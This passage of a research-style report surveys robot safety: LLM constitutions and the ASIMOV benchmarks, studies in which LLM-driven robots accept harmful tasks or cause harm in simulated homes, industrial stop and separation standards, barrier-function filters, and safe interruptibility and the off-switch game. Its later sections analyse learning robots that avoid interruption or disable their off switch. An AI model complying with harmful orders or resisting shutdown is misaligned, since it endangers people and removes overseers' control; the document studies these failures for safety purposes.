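The main result is a rise in the average from 58.6% to 84.3%, but most of that rise comes from the swapped condition, which favours constitutions. The added instruction told the model to keep to its constitution if it had one. A model without a constitution also had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, which the team acknowledges put it at a disadvantage.

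Under normal conditions the best constitution gained only about four points, and some of that gain will be luck because it was the best of 339 attempts. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" reached 86.3%. Asimov's laws also did well despite the ambiguities Clarke found in them, presumably because the model resolves them using what it learned in training. The 32 generated rules did worse than no rules until the team amended them. On the injury questions, a set of six generated rules raised the score from 89.7% to 94.7%.

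Longer constitutions held up better in the swapped condition because specific rules depend less on the model's concept of good. A corrupted model interprets "Do not exit the fenced area" the same way a sound one does. But the longest constitution in the table is roughly 50,000 words, which is slow for a robot to process at every decision and too long for most people to review.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the benchmark with a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenes, 287 short generated videos and 164 images that come with a rule about the robot's body. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time, identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. On video, GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower. The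 best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%.

Of these tests, the one on rules about the robot's body is closest to a constitution in use. Under one rule, each arm can carry 10 kg, the robot must use both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg, and it cannot lift more. The model must point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the rule, most often when it concerned the shape or type of the gripper. Models broke fewer rules when they had more computing time before answering, especially small models. After the team trained one of Google's robot models on just 200 examples of listing every object and checking each against the rule, it broke fewer rules than any other model.

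Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, its current reasoning model for robots, in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Parada introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for a model that directs a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It tests whether the directing model refuses unsafe commands, can tell if a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

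### Tests of harmful compliance

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would accept orders to harm, rob or discriminate against people. They told four chatbots that they were controlling a robot and had them rate 31 harmful tasks, including theft and blackmail. A chatbot failed if it rated any task acceptable. HuggingChat, which ran on Llama 2, accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid. Ratings depended heavily on wording. Every chatbot rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but two accepted a plain description of photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

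Under a second criterion in the study, a chatbot failed if it rated a harmful task feasible. This is harsh, because someone can correctly say that a theft is feasible without agreeing to commit it.

To test for discrimination, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the start of a sentence about a robot's work, with a description of a person inserted. GPT-3.5 gave blind and paralysed people low trust as partners in a factory task. Mistral 7B rated Black, Arab, Muslim and Jewish people, among others, as high security risks. A constitution that forbids discrimination would catch an openly biased instruction. It would be less likely to catch a robot that stands further away from some people than from others, because each choice looks harmless and the bias shows only when the choices are compared.

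King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) announced the journal version and called robots that run on popular models unsafe for general use. The chatbots in the safety test dated from December 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the team's demand for independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine, does not depend on them.

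Later tests put the models in control of simulated robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, reports that in a test called SafeAgentBench, the most cautious of eight agents rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks. In AgentSafe, another test in the survey with 1,350 hazardous tasks, many agents perceived a hazard but did not account for it in their plans.

Chang and colleagues found the same gap in the newest models, though the best now refuse far more often. They built 91 dangerous household scenes for a simulated robot arm. In one, a burner is lit and the robot is told to put a tissue box on the stove. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse. The simulator records harm if the dangerous arrangement occurs, such as the box resting on the lit burner. In a separate run, the models saw the same scenes and instructions but only had to say whether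 complying would be risky.

| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

In the remaining runs, the robot neither refused for safety reasons nor caused harm, usually because it failed at the task. Across all twelve models, agents caused harm in 37.4% of runs. The rate was 49.7% when only the picture revealed the danger and 25.2% when the original instruction stated it. Poisoning had the highest rate, at 61.1%; placing a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, for example, is easy and looks innocent.

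The first column of the table may overstate how well the models recognize danger, because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about dangerous scenes, and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Still, the records of the harmful runs suggest that the gap is real. In 48.7% of them, the agent's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 26.2%, they mentioned one or the other but no danger. In 16.3%, the agent noted a danger and went ahead, often with a precaution that did not work. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of a cat while closing a microwave door, but hit the cat.

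Vision-language-action models (VLAs) almost never declined a task. The released version of one VLA, π0.5, caused harm in only 19.0% of runs, mainly because it could do so few of the tasks. After further training on harmless demonstrations, it could do more of them, and the rate rose to 34.6%.

These agents had no constitution, and their standing instructions did not mention safety. When the team added a reminder that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings, harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. Having the agents write out their reasoning before acting made hardly any difference. A short reminder can therefore change what a robot does, but a constitution check may help more. It has the model assess each action for danger in a separate step before acting, and these models recognised about nine in ten of the dangers when asked. Measuring the benefit would require adding the check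 to the same scenes and counting both the harm it prevents and the harmless jobs it blocks.

### Conflicts, misperception and probability

Rules written one at a time can conflict. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions" and also not to hesitate to activate emergency systems. A robot that finds smoke in an empty building cannot follow both literally. Weld and Etzioni's planner had a fixed ranking for such cases, but here the model has to choose which rule to follow, and it may choose differently next time. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting conflicts to future work and note that amended rules increasingly resemble one another.

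A model's verdict also depends on what it perceives. Misperception caused most of the violations in Waldner and colleagues' experiment with the cube, but explained only 8.7% of the harmful runs in Chang and colleagues' study of household scenes. But every hazard in those scenes was in plain view from the start, and 88% of the safe refusals came before the arm had moved. The drop in scores from text to video suggests that models are worse at handling hazards that appear partway through a task, such as a child walking in.

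Even with a clear view and consistent rules, the model's verdict is only probably correct. The best constitution reached 87.7% agreement under normal conditions, so about one verdict in eight was wrong. The benchmark consists of deliberately difficult cases, so a robot folding laundry would err less often, but such a score cannot provide a guarantee like the one Dennis and colleagues could derive from their model checker. People can also circumvent such rules.

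### Constitutions as one layer among several

The developers reply that they never meant a constitution to work alone. When it launched its first Gemini robot models in March 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a layered approach, from low-level motor control up to the meaning of a scene. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* likens the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where "no single slice is a perfect barrier" but together they help prevent accidents. Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that require safety guarantees.

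The paper also proposes a "safety brain", a protected module separate from the main model that checks every command before it reaches the robot's body. The full module has not been built, but the paper tests the check on seven dangerous driving commands, such as running a stop sign, assuming the main model had already issued them. The check caught five of the seven without a constitution and all seven with some constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when the prompt included instructions to reason step by step and stressed that the situation was real. In this very small sample, the check mattered at least as much as the written rules.

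Some newer safeguards still rely on a model's output. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. The reasoning model can trigger that stop only if it detects the person. If it doesn't, the person's safety depends on lower-level controls that limit the robot's movements regardless of the model's output.

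## Limits on speed, force and distance, and monitors that enforce them

Industrial robots had lower-level controls of this kind long before anyone connected them to language models. The controls compare a measured distance, speed or force with a fixed limit, and slow or stop the robot when the measurement crosses it, without needing information about the robot's task.

### Fences, stops and the 2025 standard

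The oldest restriction is a fence with a switch on the gate, so that opening the gate stops the robot. Where workers often need to reach in, factories can replace part of the fence with a light curtain, a row of parallel beams that stops the robot when something blocks one. Robots also have emergency stop buttons, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety standards treat the button as a supplement to the other measures. Somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. After a stop, the robot must stay still until a person resets it.

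The electrical standard for machinery defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine and then cuts their power, and a category 2 stop leaves the motors powered after the machine has stopped. Category 0 is the easiest to make reliable, because two switches in series can each cut the power if the other sticks. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite one of the company's reference designs, which stops a machine this way. From button to switches, it has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 15,000 years of continuous use, which puts it in the highest of the five reliability grades for safety controls.

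The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install them in a working cell. ISO published new editions of both in 2025. ISO (2025) limits Part 2 to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, where the people near the robot are working adults. Part 2 excludes military, police, medical and household robots, and service robots that the public can approach. If an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, Part 2 does not cover the hazards of the platform's movement. A warehouse robot like Proteus therefore needs the standard for driverless industrial trucks instead.

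Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the new edition with the one from 2011. The old Part 2 generally set a single reliability grade for safety functions but let integrators deviate from it after a risk assessment. The new one has a binding table with a minimum grade for each function. Integrators must also assess the risk of cyberattack, because an intruder who remotely disables a safety function can injure somebody. When a technician works close to a robot running at "reduced speed", the robot may move at no more than 250 mm per second.

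ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers use for arms designed to work beside people without a fence. ISO now holds that only an application can be collaborative, meaning the arm together with its tool, workpiece and task. The same arm may handle a box of paper tissues in one factory and hot metal bolts in another, so a buyer can learn very little from the label "collaborative" about whether the finished cell is safe.

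### Limits on force and pressure

Some applications allow the robot to touch people if it does so gently. ISO distinguishes transient contact, where the arm bumps into somebody who can recoil, from quasi-static contact, where it traps a hand against a table. For both kinds, the standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, taken from an earlier specification that based them on pain thresholds.

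This table is in an "informative" annex, so it is formally guidance, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the binding text refers to it and that integrators must now measure forces and pressures in contact events. They do so with an instrument whose springs and padding imitate the give of a human body. Integrators can therefore detect a breach before anyone starts work, which is not possible with most restrictions on robots.

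The measurement covers only the spots where the integrator places the gauge, and Hartmann and colleagues say that choosing them takes experience. They suggest using simulations to find the worst spots. They also expect the extra work to raise engineering costs, which may discourage some companies from removing the fence.

Impact force grows with the speed and mass of the moving object, so a limit on force is in practice a limit on speed. Designers can allow slightly higher speeds by rounding edges and adding soft surfaces. Hartmann and colleagues think that for faster work it will often be better to keep the robot away from people.

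### The separation distance

This second approach, speed and separation monitoring, requires a distance large enough for the robot to stop before it and a person meet. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the earlier specification:

*Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r*

- *Sₚ* is the protective separation distance, the minimum gap at that moment.
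- *Sₕ* is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- *Sᵣ* is how far the robot moves while its sensors and controller react.
- *Sₛ* is how far it moves while braking.
- *C* allows for intrusion, such as an arm reaching past the point where the sensor registers a body.
- *Z_d* and *Z_r* allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The error in the robot's position is typically 0.1 mm, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, while the error in the person's position may be much larger because a laser scanner or camera has to find them. The 2025 edition puts the separation formulas in a binding annex, so integrators can no longer treat them as optional.

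Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake at a uniform rate, and the allowances add up to 0.2 m. The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 s and covers 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m while reacting and another 0.15 m while braking, at an average speed of 0.5 m/s. The total is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m.

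The person's movement accounts for well over half of that distance, so the main way to shrink it is to stop the robot sooner. If the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes just as hard, it needs 0.15 s to brake, and the required distance falls to about 0.69 m. A robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches, as long as it slows down.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common way to limit a robot's speed near people. A laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. When a person enters the outer zone, the robot's permitted speed falls in proportion to their distance, reaching zero at the edge of the inner zone. The paper proposes recording where workers walk and using that data to redraw the zones so that they waste less space and time.

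### Why a walking robot cannot simply lose power

All of this assumes that a robot is safe once it stops. An arm bolted to the floor or a wheeled cart stays put once its brakes are on, even without power. But a walking humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so if an emergency stop cuts their power, it falls and could land on the person who pressed the button.

Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". To locate it, they surrounded a humanoid, the Unitree G1, with ordinary certified safety equipment. The robot carried small cubes along a conveyor in a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m, with a light curtain across the open side. When something broke the beam, a safety controller sent a wireless command to stand still and balance. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the curtain and the safety controller with established methods. They have no such methods for the robot's response, because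 the robot receives the command on an ordinary computer and carries it out with the manufacturer's own balancing software.

The robot is also slow to stop. The electronics took roughly a tenth of a second, but the robot needed 0.3 to 1.0 s to come to rest, depending partly on where it was in its stride, because a humanoid on one foot has to put the other down first. Braking harder may be more dangerous than braking gently, since stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over.

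Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time from broken beam to standstill at about 1.1 s. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side. The 1.1 s figure is a little optimistic because it assumes a 39 ms delay for the wireless link, but the link's timer allows up to 192 ms before it forces a stop. With a 192 ms delay, the total is nearly 1.3 s.

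The team tested one failure on the real robot by breaking the connection in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 s and stayed on its feet. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to establish a failure rate near one in millions of hours. The team left full measurements of stopping distance for a later study.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a humanoid can stop safely. They gave the G1 a fallback controller that brings it to a standing pose with its arms in a set position. They recorded the robot at work, replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator, triggered the stop at each one and noted whether the simulated robot fell or hit something. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome. Stopping was fairly safe while the robot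 was walking. It was most dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down an object, because moving the arms to their set position could swing them into the furniture.

On five new runs of the real robot, the network caught 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail. It recognised only 70% of the moments when a stop would succeed, so a robot that obeyed it would often halt unnecessarily. In simulation, the strictest setting caught over 99% of the failures, and Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies a recognised industrial safety level. That claim seems premature because the figure comes from the simulator and the same setting misjudged 38% of the safe moments. Three of these researchers also worked on the study of the fail-passive gap, according to which a monitor learned from data does not by itself supply the evidence a certifier needs.

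ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels, is still being drafted. In a notice about the proposed work, BSI, the British standards body, explained that it was needed because the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industry. Factories were already using self-balancing robots by then. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable.

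In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft open for comment and planned a separate second part on installing the robots. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that the standard was still unpublished and had no announced publication date. ISO (2026) published tests for legged robots in July, but they measure how well a service robot walks, and ISO states that they are not for checking safety requirements.

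### Backup controllers and shields

A light curtain monitors the space around a robot, while a safety filter checks the robot's commands. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) describes safety filters that can work with any controller, changing its commands as little as possible to keep the robot away from obstacles. The main controller can be a large neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety argument depends on the filter.

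One design pairs the main controller with a simple backup controller. For a wheeled robot, the backup may do nothing except brake in a straight line. Before each command goes through, a filter predicts where the robot will be a moment later and checks whether the backup could still bring it to a safe stop from there. If so, the command passes; otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it can still stop the robot safely. The robot starts in a state from which the backup can stop it safely, and every command that passes the check keeps it in such a state, so it stays safe as long as the predictions are right. Engineers have to verify the backup and the check, but not the main controller.

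The best-tested example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, used in fighter aircraft. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted escape path with a map of the terrain, and pulls up if the pilot is about to lose the last chance to do so. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16.

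The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one may simply be older. The 98% is an estimate from the system's developers, but the individual saves are hard to dispute. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who blacked out from the force of a turn and woke up because the aircraft had recovered by itself.

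Pilots would not tolerate a ground-collision avoidance system that took control whenever they flew low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, lists among the design rules that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". This is easier to achieve in the air than in a warehouse, because mountains don't move and the system can look them up on a map. A warehouse robot has to detect the people around it with its sensors and predict where they will go next.

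Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. The engineer writes a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings with a limited number of states. Software works out in advance the states from which the machine can always keep obeying the rule. During training and afterwards, the shield blocks any action that would take the machine out of those states.

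Suppose a cleaning robot must never run out of power away from its charger. If it is three moves from the charger and has charge for four, it could clean a square one move further away without immediately breaking the rule. But it would then be four moves away with charge for three, so the shield blocks the move. A check of only the current step would allow it.

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or correct its choice afterwards. If the shield corrects silently, the learner may keep choosing dangerous actions because it never experiences the consequences, and it then depends on the shield permanently. Designers can discourage this by adding a penalty for each correction. The shield's guarantee, like Dennis and colleagues' proof about robots on a grid, holds only for the model of the surroundings.

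### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction that grows as the danger gets closer. The engineer defines a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then requires that

*rate of change of h ≥ −αh*

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero, it must shrink more and more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. From a starting margin *h₀*, the rule guarantees that after *t* seconds the margin is at least *h₀e^(−αt)*, which never reaches zero.

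Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. The margin is the distance minus 0.5 m. At 1.1 m, the margin is 0.6 m, and with α = 1 per second it may shrink at no more than 0.6 m/s. If the main controller requests 1.0 m/s straight towards the person, the filter cuts the speed to 0.6 m/s. At 0.7 m from the person, the limit would be 0.2 m/s. Beyond 1.5 m, the filter leaves the command unchanged. Doubling α would delay the first correction until the robot was 1.0 m away, so it would work faster but have to slow down more sharply.

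In general, the filter computes the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the requested one. For a large class of machines, this calculation is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s when it is 1.1 m away, the rule still allows the margin to shrink at no more than 0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 1.0 m/s. If there is a wall behind the robot, or if it can't reverse that quickly, no permissible command satisfies the rule and the guarantee no longer holds.

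The simple margin also ignores braking, as if the robot could change speed instantly. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *h* as the closest the person and the robot are predicted to come if the robot braked now, minus the minimum distance. The prediction accounts for whether the person is speeding up or slowing down. This makes *h* similar to the separation formula, except that the standard version assumes the person keeps walking at a constant speed.

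Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes every state from which a crash is unavoidable, is another way to get a trustworthy *h*. The 2022 paper on refining barrier functions uses it to improve an *h* that an engineer guessed or a network learned. Sun and colleagues note that the computation quickly becomes impractical for a machine with as many joints as a humanoid.

### Measured results on robots

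Parma and colleagues compared filters against a standard distance monitor in simulation, using a person's recorded movements. A robot arm repeated a pick-and-place job for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours.

| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached | Average speed, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distance monitor | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, arm free to leave its path | 994 | 62.9% | not applicable |
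| Barrier function, arm kept near its path | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The standard monitor restricted the robot so much that it did little work. The arm completed the most laps with the filter in the second row, but it dodged the person by swinging widely, missed over a third of its target points and intruded into the operator's space. Keeping the arm within a narrow tube around its planned path prevented most of these problems but reduced the number of laps by about a fifth.

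Laps measure productivity, though, and the safety evidence is weaker. When Parma and colleagues ran the third controller on a real arm with a live person, *h* sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, who had approached faster than the arm could reverse. The arm braked and then backed off, and the researchers suggest a larger minimum distance to deal with this. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is true only while some command satisfies the rule. The solver also missed its 2 ms deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and each time the controller repeated its previous command.

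Other trials on hardware show the same small breaches. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested filters on a delivery robot among obstacles, in ten trials per method. In a recorded example, the margin dipped slightly below zero, perhaps because of sensor noise or an imperfect model of the robot. The robot hit nothing because the researchers had drawn every obstacle slightly larger than it was. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an operator steered a humanoid's hand towards an obstacle. The filter kept the hand clear in some runs, but in one set of three trials the hand's modelled outline overlapped the obstacle's every time, by up to 8 cm. The paper concludes that the filter works if one setting is chosen appropriately, which an engineer would have to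 do before the robot meets a person.

A filter must also be fast. *Layered Safety* (2026) combined a slow filter that plans ahead with a fast one that reacts, and tested the combination on a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The slow filter alone failed all ten trials with a moving obstacle because it updated its commands too rarely. The combination had the highest success rate in every experiment, including one in which the researchers rolled a yoga ball at the humanoid at 1.1 m/s.

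The safety filter in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) needs only an ordinary colour camera. It learned in simulation to imitate a filter that was given the exact positions of all obstacles, and it takes 9.2 ms per decision. In 180 runs of a wheeled robot, some with the filter and some without, it reduced collisions with both fixed and moving obstacles in most cases. The robot also ran out of time more often with the filter, because it slowed down in crowded places.

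These results suggest that filters make robots collide less, and that the good ones lose less working time than a standard distance monitor. But the trials number in the tens or hundreds, mostly in laboratories, and nobody could derive from them a failure rate like the one for two switches and a button. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (November 2026) has a useful design for comparing filters. It sends a humanoid towards a bin in ten fixed layouts, the same for every filter, and records whether the robot collides, its speed and how often the filter intervenes.

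### How these limits fail

The separation formula allows for a sensor that misplaces a person by a few centimetres, but not for one that misses the person altogether. Certified light curtains address this with a simple design that detects a solid object when it blocks a beam, and with electronics that test themselves for faults. Neural networks that find people in camera images have no comparable record of reliability. Ding and colleagues added a laser-based obstacle stop to their humanoid, but left it out of their safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was. This may improve, as Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to offer certified systems that track people in real time.

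A filter can also have accurate sensor data and still predict the wrong movement. The worked example above assumed a person walking at 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m before the robot stopped, so the required distance would be 1.65 m instead of 1.09 m. Predictions of the robot's own movement can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues found that their monitor still worked well when they changed the simulated joints and motors, but when they made the floor grippier, the share of dangerous stops that it caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot tipped over when its feet could not slip a little.

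People can also bypass the equipment, for example by bridging a gate switch that keeps interrupting their work. The new edition of ISO 10218 includes guidance on preventing this at stations where workers load parts by hand. Whether a learning machine could learn to avoid being stopped is a separate problem.

The hardest harms to prevent are those that can't easily be expressed as a distance or a force. ISO 10218 does not cover the dangers of loads such as molten metal and acid. When a robot puts a medicine bottle within a baby's reach, as in Chang and colleagues' household tests, every movement may be slow, gentle and far from anyone, so a filter would allow them all. An engineer could add a rule to keep medicine away from babies, but the filter would then need a way to recognise the bottle and the baby, and its guarantee would be only as reliable as that recognition.

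Stopping can also cause harm. An arm that stops with someone's hand trapped under it may go on pressing, and a robot that halts in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out. A designer who has to choose one safe response for every emergency will usually make the robot stop, but that may be the wrong choice for a machine that lifts patients or carries hot liquids.

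## Interrupting a learning machine and limiting what it learns after sale

A learning machine can learn unwanted behaviour from being stopped, even if its stop button works perfectly. If every stop reduces the machine's reward, training may lead it to avoid places where people press the button, or to disable the button if it can. A robot that keeps learning after sale may also gradually come to behave differently from the one an inspector tested, which makes its approval less durable.

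### How interruptions bias learning

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and the operator then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it receives no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to get outside, a trip there has an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes, which the operator did not intend to teach it.

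The aim of the paper is a robot that learns its task as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with an "interruption policy" such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. Once someone has pressed the button in situation *s* at time *t*, the robot follows

- the interruption policy with probability *θₜ · I(s)*, and
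- its own policy otherwise.

The designers set *I(s)* to 1 where the button should take full effect and to 0 where it should have none. The factor *θₜ* caps the probability that the robot obeys. It starts below 1, because a robot that people stop every time it reaches the door will never learn the value of carrying boxes, and then rises towards 1. A learning method is safely interruptible if, for any *I* and any interruption policy, some schedule for raising *θₜ* lets the robot's own policy become as good in the long run as the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

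Because of the cap, the robot ignores some button presses early in training. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but it defeats the purpose of the button on a real robot arm.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa needs a change

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, both move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

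*Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)*

*Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, the action the robot actually took next)*

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

When the warehouse robot goes out into the rain and the operator shuts it down, Q-learning values going outside by the best action available there, which is to carry a box. The forced shutdown affects only the estimate for shutting down, so going outside keeps its high value. Sarsa instead uses the action that followed, which was the shutdown, so its estimate for going outside falls.

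Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a small change. When someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action. They prove that this version is safely interruptible, as Q-learning already is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, notes that policy-gradient methods share Sarsa's weakness, though a simple modification sometimes removes it. These methods adjust the policy directly according to the rewards it earns, and engineers often use them to train walking robots.

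The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, no irreversible mistakes, and a robot that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. None of these assumptions holds in a warehouse. Indifference to interruption is also sometimes the wrong goal. A robot that knows it will be switched off at 2 a.m. every night should put down its load beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong leave such scheduled stops for later work. With several learning robots, interrupting one may also change what the group learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem.

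### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility concerns what a robot learns from past stops, but a robot that plans ahead could work out, without ever having been stopped, that being off would prevent it from finishing its job. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such a robot would leave its off switch enabled. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

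A robot might believe that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot instead defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot gains by leaving its off switch working because the human's choice gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

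Now let the human make the wrong choice at rate *e*, whichever kind of action she faces. Deferring is then worth

*0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e*

This falls below 4 once *e* exceeds one third, and the robot does better by bypassing her. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so bypassing her becomes better at an error rate of just under 10%. A robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to tolerate any human error. Training that makes a robot overconfident therefore weakens its reason to keep the switch, even if its goals stay the same.

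A flat error rate is harsher than the paper's model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of that model, the human would wrongly stop the +10 action 27% of the time but let the −20 action through only 12% of the time, so deferring would be worth about 5.4, still more than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later generalised the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. Uncertainty may not be enough to prevent this.

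Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes wrong to defer to a person. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the robot then has to judge whether it is dealing with a toddler or a competent adult, and it could mistake a competent operator for a toddler. A manufacturer can avoid leaving that judgment to the robot by deciding who has access to the switch and putting the switch beyond the robot's control.

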